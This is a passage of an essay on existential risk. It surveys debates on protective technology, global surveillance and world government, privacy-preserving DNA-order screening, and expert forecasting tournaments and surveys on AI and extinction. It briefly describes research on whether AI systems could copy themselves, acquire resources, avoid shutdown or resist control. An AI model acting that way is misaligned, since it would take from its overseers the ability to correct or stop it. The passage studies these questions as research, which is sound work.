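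Nielsen thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has worked out how to make protective work profitable. A company that cleans the air in one office can charge the tenants, but it cannot charge everyone else in the city who avoids infection as a result. Governments and charities could pay for protective work, as they already do for much vaccine research. Buterin and others are also trying to design financial tools that reward people for providing such shared benefits.

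People also have to tell protective work from dangerous work in advance. In 1980 the social scientist David Collingridge observed that nobody knows what a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and by the time people know, it is hard to change. According to Nielsen, physicists' discoveries between 1901 and 1932 looked entirely beneficial, yet they helped make nuclear weapons possible.

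Reviewers who are usually right can still do harm by stopping protective research. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 research projects are dangerous and 200 are protective, and that reviewers judge nine in ten projects correctly. They would stop nine of the dangerous projects, but also 99 harmless ones, about 20 of them protective. Whether this made the world safer would depend on how much damage the nine dangerous projects would have done and how badly people needed the 20 protective ones.

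Tabarrok cites this kind of mistake as a reason not to leave the choice to governments. He adds that bans affect the wrong people most. If an international body banned a new way of enriching uranium, power companies would obey, but a government that wanted a bomb might not. He therefore prefers funding beneficial research to banning dangerous research, because a wrongly funded project usually still does some good. This preference is sensible when reviewers are mostly guessing, but it is less convincing for projects whose main purpose is plainly destructive. Specialists can also sometimes identify a danger decades ahead, as they did with mirror bacteria.

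Another limit of differential development, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that delaying a dangerous technology helps only if a defence eventually arrives. If destruction remained easier than protection however far technology advanced, people would need some way to stop everyone who might use such a technology.

### Preventive policing and world government

Bostrom argues that only two changes would give civilization a general ability to survive dangerous technologies. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction, and the world would need a way to stop states from fighting or refusing to cooperate.

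To show what the first might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI examines the recordings, blurs intimate parts of the body, and alerts human officers to anything suspicious, who can then question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, which in total is less than 1 per cent of world GDP. It might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

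False alarms would be a serious problem even if the technology worked very well. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass murder, and the system flags all of them but also flags one innocent person in a thousand. Among eight billion people, it would flag 8,000 plotters and eight million innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To meet even that ratio, the system could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

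Surveillance within countries would do little to stop an arms race between them, and Bostrom concedes that it might even help governments fight larger wars. He therefore adds global governance, which could order every state to give up a weapon and send inspectors to check. It could also make reluctant states watch their own citizens. The inspection body might keep some nuclear weapons in case a country tried to violate the ban.

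Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work. International agreements can take decades, and a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas somebody could publish a catastrophic discovery next week. But Bostrom offers no overall verdict on whether governments should start building the panopticon. He admits that it could protect tyrants from rebellion and silence unpopular opinions, and that a bad world government might never fall.

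Tabarrok replies that such a state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Its first task would be to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, blame minorities for its failures, and suppress any new technology that might help its opponents. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, including nuclear weapons and an AI system that watched everyone on Earth and could send armed police. Some of the worst disasters in history happened when governments killed or starved their own people, and under a world state nobody could flee abroad or get help from outside.

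His other main point is that a government with the power to solve a problem may not want to. Many states could tax pollution within their own borders but subsidize fossil fuels instead, because the companies and voters who benefit are well organized. A world government would have similar incentives and even less competition.

This is a strong objection to treating a world state as a safe default, but it does not settle the matter, because the comparison depends on two unknown risks. If unrestrained technology had a 1 per cent chance of devastating civilization each year, and a world state had a 0.1 per cent chance of turning murderous, the state would be safer; if the figures were reversed, it would be much more dangerous. People know a good deal about how states become murderous and almost nothing about how common recipes for ruin are, so it would be reckless to accept the known danger to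 avoid one that may not exist.

Tabarrok accepts that more modest measures could help, such as closer international monitoring of nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom also supports limited steps, including background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it to anyone. They disagree about whether such steps could be enough. Bostrom thinks they would cover only some of the possible dangers.

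### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that would prevent catastrophes and leave everyone at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", where "provably" means very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical, so that people would not have to trust whoever ran the system. He sees it as an extension of older safeguards such as search warrants and the separation of powers.

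His most detailed example is the screening of DNA orders. Companies that do about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis belong to a consortium whose members check customers and compare their orders with a list of dangerous sequences. Members keep records of every order for at least eight years. A rival or a spy could learn a customer's research plans from the records, and an attacker might find the list useful.

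Cryptography could reduce both problems. A screening service can check an encrypted order without learning what the customer wants to make. The list can stay encrypted too, so that trusted experts can add to it without revealing their additions to anyone else. The company could also keep an encrypted record of orders that nobody can routinely read. If a new disease appeared, investigators could check whether it matched any order. If it did, an independent authority could release a key to identify the customer, much as a judge issues a warrant. A collaboration called SecureDNA has built a prototype with some of these features.

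This screening is an improvement on the panopticon because it covers one narrow activity and limits what the watchers can learn. But it still depends on companies joining. If a consortium member turns someone away, that person can try a company outside the consortium, and someone with a machine that makes DNA at home might avoid screening altogether. Governments could make screening compulsory, but they would have to agree on it internationally.

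Watchers may also not understand what they see. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century general who learns about the Manhattan Project. The general could tell from its size and secrecy that it was important, but could not guess why anyone would process so much uranium. Screening may similarly miss a new design that does not resemble any known danger. Nielsen concludes that defenders need to understand the science better than attackers do, and to keep improving their methods as attackers improve theirs.

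Defence work also trains people who could become attackers. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had helped with the investigation. Good cryptography would not have stopped an attacker who already had the material and the skill.

Many people tell Nielsen that widespread surveillance always leads to tyranny. He replies that this cannot be true of provably beneficial surveillance, by definition. The reply is correct but does not show that such a system is possible, and Nielsen accepts that nobody yet knows how to build one. His better evidence is that companies already hold enormous amounts of personal information and have done less harm than he would have expected in 2000. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. But Apple operates mostly under governments that voters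 can remove and courts that can punish it. A system meant to stop every recipe for ruin would need to keep working under much worse governments.

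## Surveys and forecasts of who holds these beliefs

Whether people think drastic safeguards are worth discussing depends partly on whether they expect anyone to find a recipe for ruin. When Nielsen began asking people about this, he expected everyone to have an instinctive yes or no. He also met a third group who did not want to discuss it at all, and who in effect assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

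### Training as an explanation

Nielsen thinks people disagree because they rely on intuitions from their own training. He writes that nobody is an expert on ASI, just as nobody in the eighteenth century was an expert on cars. People in each profession therefore treat it as a familiar kind of problem. Economists ask what will happen to wages, lawyers ask who owns the copyright, and security specialists look for new weaknesses.

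Physicists, chemists and biologists who know the history of their fields have often seen simple rules produce surprising results, from fire to nuclear chain reactions. Nielsen thinks this makes them take seriously what may still be undiscovered in nature. Economists more often study how people cope with scarcity, for example by finding substitutes when a material becomes expensive. Someone with that background may expect people to adapt to a new danger too.

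Understanding a danger well does not make someone an expert on how to defend against it. Nielsen noticed that specialists in ancient climates often understood global warming very well but knew little about carbon capture. He is also wary of people on his own side, because many of the firmest believers in existential risk from ASI have no relevant scientific training and take their intuitions from science fiction, where a plot can convince readers without obeying the laws of physics.

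The evidence for this hypothesis is mostly Nielsen's conversations. He has put his oracle questions to many people and reports that quite a few scientists with a broad knowledge of technology, though not all, found recipes for ruin plausible. He gives no count, and the people who discuss such questions with him are not a random sample. Rutherford is a clear exception to the hypothesis, since he knew as well as anyone how surprising nuclei could be and still dismissed nuclear power. Jones, Trammell and Clancy are also exceptions, since they trained as economists but take extinction seriously enough to model it.

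A proper test would require asking random samples of physicists, chemists, economists and security specialists about each of the seven beliefs separately. If Nielsen is right, physicists should accept the hidden-danger belief more often than economists, and security specialists should be the most likely to think attackers have the advantage. Physicists and economists have no obvious reason to differ about how many people want to commit mass murder, so if physicists were more pessimistic about that too, the cause would probably be something other than their knowledge of matter.

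To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 per cent agreement in one field and 30 per cent in another, the survey would need about 360 people from each field. Researchers would also have to question students before and after their training, because people who already expect nature to be surprising may be more likely to choose physics.

The closest existing evidence does not support the hypothesis. In its regular panel on the future of AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found only small differences between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, people in industry and policy experts. But those forecasts were about AI progress and its effects, not about what dangers are physically possible, and the comparison did not look at physicists or chemists separately.

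### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to measure expert opinion on extinction is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate change, or superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarizes the results. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100.

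| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.01% | 1% |

The median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance that some disaster would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median specialist gave 20 per cent. The specialists' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for a disaster of this size but six times theirs for extinction, so much of the disagreement must be about whether anyone would survive the worst disasters. A superforecaster could accept most of the seven beliefs and still think that killing everybody is extremely hard.

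In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that participants spent four months exchanging arguments and could win money for persuading others, but neither side moved the other much. They think this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

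Specialists and experienced forecasters may not have changed their minds much partly because they already knew the main arguments. That would not explain why they had reached such different conclusions in the first place.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024.

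The AI results are weaker evidence for the specialists than they seem. On the Olympiad and three other tests of AI, specialists gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, they would together favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence. They are also evidence about the speed of AI progress, and someone who predicts that correctly can still be wrong about extinction.

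Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. People with better short-term records were neither more nor less worried about the long term, so accuracy doesn't help to choose between the two sides. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule does well in most years, but it would not predict an unprecedented disaster.

Many more questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent.

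### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The institute asked them to find out exactly why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The worried participants were specialists, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

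At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.1 per cent. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Little of this small change was due to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

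Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

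The participants disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last two correspond fairly closely to the attack-advantage and no-brakes beliefs. More general attitudes lay behind these disagreements. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

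The two groups agreed much more about the long run. Sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Several sceptics said that even a 1 per cent risk of extinction was alarmingly high. The project had only 22 participants, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. It is good evidence that intelligent people can understand each other's reasons and still disagree about the nearer-term risk by a factor of more than a hundred.

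### Whether the beliefs form a bundle

Calling these beliefs a "bundle" implies that people who hold one of the seven tend to hold the others. Apparently no published survey has measured all seven in the same people, so nobody knows whether this is true.

In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Because these dangers involve different technologies, the pattern is some indirect evidence that a general attitude to risk, or to society's ability to cope, influences all three estimates.

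Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs about AI. The first was the view that AI is a tool people can control. Respondents who agreed that future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to agree that people could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The second was the view that AI is an agent that might resist control. Respondents with this view expected advanced systems to try to preserve themselves and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

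The clusters were loose, because Field counted beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in another. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and about ten of the participants were AI safety researchers. Some experts combined views from both clusters. Although 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent said people generally overstate those risks.

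Field suspects that some scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research. Of the participants, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also gave participants short texts to read, some by well-known writers on the danger, but their opinions hardly changed.

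Someone who reached each of the seven beliefs separately, from different evidence, would have a stronger case than someone whose general pessimism made all seven seem obvious. A sceptic's case is likewise weaker if they reject all seven because the world has usually turned out fine.

### Newer surveys

Estimates of the danger from AI vary enormously with who answers and what the question is.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
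|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power | 5% |
| People at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
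| Audience before a talk at Harvard | Existential catastrophe if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded | 50% |

The people at the summit work on these risks, so most had already decided that the danger was serious. Only 59 allowed the organizers to use their answers, which ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Their median is evidence of what leading figures in one community think, but very little evidence of what scientists in general think.

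The figure for AI researchers comes from a much larger survey, which has run four times since 2016 according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, whose mean answer was 16.2 per cent, far above the median of 5, because a minority gave very high numbers. Other participants, asked about the narrower danger that people would be unable to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the researchers' answers depended on what the wording brought to mind, and the 5 per cent is not a measurement of the risk.

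Nielsen also objects to such numbers because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He has heard people at AI companies quote their "probability of doom" as if their own choices had no effect on it. A single probability also mixes an opinion about the technology with an opinion about how people will respond to it. Two people who agree on how dangerous a technology is might give probabilities of 2 and 30 per cent because one trusts governments more.

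*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the Harvard audience's median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, which fits the idea that the tournament's participants barely changed theirs because they had already heard the arguments. The audience was self-selected, and a survey from one evening cannot show whether the change lasted.

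The public and experts also differ about AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 42 per cent agreed. These answers do not measure belief in existential risk, because someone can expect AI to do good on the whole and still see a small chance of disaster.

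The same survey found that experience can change the minds of people whom argument does not persuade. Superforecasters had most often expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as the most important technology of a decade, such as credit cards. Nine months later, in spring 2026, they most often compared it to the most important technology of a century, such as electricity. The experts' expectations rose too, but by about half as much.

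### Vivid stories, old prophecies and self-interest

Some explanations of these beliefs are meant to discredit them. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely a flood somewhere in North America was to drown more than 1,000 people in the next year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any flood caused by a California earthquake is also a flood in North America. A detailed story about a stolen virus may seem likely for the same reason.

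Steven Pinker, who bet against Rees on bioterror, makes a broader version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He writes that people can imagine any number of disasters, and that giving each a small made-up probability makes doom look almost certain. He adds that people who predict doom sound serious, while optimists sound naive. He also argues that fear can do harm, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which American leaders justified by warning of weapons that did not exist.

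Émile Torres, who later co-wrote the history of the field with Beard, replied that Pinker had taken quotations out of context and misdescribed his opponents. Pinker had listed Stuart Russell among AI experts who did not share the worry, though Russell is one of the best-known people warning about it. Torres also objected that most scholars of existential risk study it because they think people can reduce it, which is the opposite of fatalism. These are good objections to Pinker's account of the field, but they don't refute his psychological point, because scholars can be sincere and still find a vivid story too convincing.

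In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) goes further and traces predictions about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of technology companies. The "singularity", a supposed moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, has the mocking nickname "the rapture of the geeks". Like religious prophecies, these predictions promise an imminent end or a perfect future, and the resemblance is closest in confident stories about superintelligence. Konopinski's calculation about the atmosphere and the experiments on mirror molecules do not resemble prophecy.

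Nielsen often hears people attribute the disagreement to self-interest, saying that sceptics want to get rich from AI and worriers want publicity or grants. He calls this "too glib", because many worried people have given up fortunes they could have made at AI companies, and sceptics want to stay alive like everyone else. The first point is persuasive, but the second is weaker. An investor who gives up a profitable AI company loses the whole profit but may hardly change the risk, since a rival will probably build the same thing, so the investor has a motive to believe that the risk is small. Nielsen himself expects money and status to draw people towards the companies, particularly while AI brings real benefits and the pessimists keep seeming wrong.

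Other explanations cast doubt on people's reasons for rejecting these beliefs. Nielsen mentions that it is unpleasant to think about billions of deaths and hard to imagine a complete break with the past. French aristocrats in the 1780s could not picture the revolution that was a few years away. The availability heuristic also makes extinction seem less likely, since nobody remembers one. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In one study, people were willing to pay on average about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

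### What the origin of a belief can show

None of these explanations shows that a belief is false, because how someone came to a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Leo Szilard had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells, and they turned out to be possible.

The origin of a belief affects how much other people should learn from someone's holding it. Suppose that physicists are good judges of hidden dangers, so that 60 per cent would believe in them if they existed and only 20 per cent if they did not. A physicist's belief would then favour the existence of hidden dangers by three to one. If 60 per cent of science fiction readers would believe in hidden dangers whether or not they existed, a reader's belief would not be evidence for or against them.

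The same reasoning applies to sceptics. If economists would doubt recipes for ruin whether or not they were possible, because their training never covers the question, then their doubt is not evidence about physics. It may still be evidence about how societies adapt, which economists do study. Nielsen's hypothesis therefore favours neither side. It is a reason to trust physicists more about what nature allows, to trust economists more about how people will respond, and to distrust anybody's instinct about the whole argument.

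### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the field of existential risk from within, arguing that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates it. They described this approach as a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism favors using technology to improve human beings. Total utilitarianism holds that a future is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so a vast population of happy people would be enormously valuable. Strong longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most.

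These values affect what counts as a catastrophe, since Bostrom's 2002 definition includes futures in which people survive but never become posthuman. Cremer and Kemp object to a small, unrepresentative group choosing such definitions for everyone. They want to separate the question of how likely extinction is from how bad it would be, and to give the public more say in what risks to take.

They also criticize the field's methods, including its reliance on speculative scenarios and on probabilities with little evidence. Grba, citing their paper, adds that researchers give AI more attention than disasters with abundant data. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the related complaint that attention to extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

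The criticism of the field's values is strong against some of its priorities but weaker against the seven beliefs. A cheap weapon could be possible whether or not anyone wants to become posthuman. The case for prevention does not depend on longtermism either, since Jones found that large spending on AI safety could be worthwhile even if future generations were given no weight. A more democratic process would not necessarily make the field less worried, because the public is less optimistic about AI than the experts are.

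The criticism of methods is harder to answer. Nobody has data on human extinction, so any estimate of its probability includes a lot of guesswork, and the guesses come mostly from people who chose to work on the subject. The tournament partly addressed this selection problem by also recruiting superforecasters from outside the field, whose estimate of extinction on the same questions was a sixth of the specialists'. The gap shows how much an estimate can depend on who makes it, though it does not prove the specialists wrong.

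### The persuasion paradoxes

Physicists once found it absurd that a moving clock runs slow, but experiments soon convinced almost all of them. Nielsen finds it depressing that nothing similar has happened with existential risk. People change their minds about details but rarely about the main question, and when they do, he thinks it is usually because their friends have. He used to blame poor arguments, but now thinks the subject itself makes good arguments hard to find, for three reasons he calls persuasion paradoxes.

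Proving that a danger exists can create it. If somebody published workable instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb, nobody could call such bombs fantasy, but anyone could try to build one. An AI investor once complained to Nielsen that pessimists never describe convincingly how things would go wrong. Nielsen sympathizes, but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving.

Another is that a convincing warning can prevent the disaster it describes. If someone had proved in the early 1940s that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, the proof would probably have prevented that disaster. The last, which applies only to ASI, is that nobody can describe in advance what only a superhuman mind could find. The writer Vernor Vinge compared the future beyond superhuman intelligence to an "opaque wall". Nielsen thinks people can still predict a little about that future, because even an ASI would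 have to obey the laws of physics and arithmetic.

Nielsen says that the paradoxes also make it harder to argue against existential risk. Nobody can rule out a method that hasn't been thought of yet. A sceptic who shows in detail why a particular weapon would fail may be telling an attacker what to fix. If the sceptic persuades everyone that a danger is imaginary, people may drop the precautions that kept them safe.

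Pessimists can explain the lack of a detailed scenario by saying it is too dangerous to publish, and the absence of a disaster by saying the warning may have worked. If both explanations are accepted, no observation seems to count against their view, but none can support it either. The missing details therefore cannot be evidence that something terrible is being hidden.

The paradoxes also leave more room for argument than Nielsen suggests. Scientists explained why mirror bacteria would be dangerous without explaining how to make them, and other scientists have been able to dispute their reasoning. If even outlining a risk in public would be dangerous, a few reviewers could examine the argument in private, though outsiders would have to trust them. Even after people heed a warning, researchers can judge it by testing the mechanism behind it, as chemists did with CFCs and ozone.

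The paradox about superhuman minds gives the most protection from refutation, because believers who rely on it do not have to describe a mechanism. But it protects only the claim that an ASI would find something people cannot imagine. Most of the seven beliefs do not need that claim, and researchers can test parts of them by tracking how quickly defences reach the people who need them, how often novices succeed in laboratories and how long moratoriums last.

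Nielsen compares the current debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they trusted different simple models. Better models and decades of measurement settled the question. Nielsen doubts that ASI will be as easy to predict, because a system much more intelligent than people might do something decisive that nobody foresaw.
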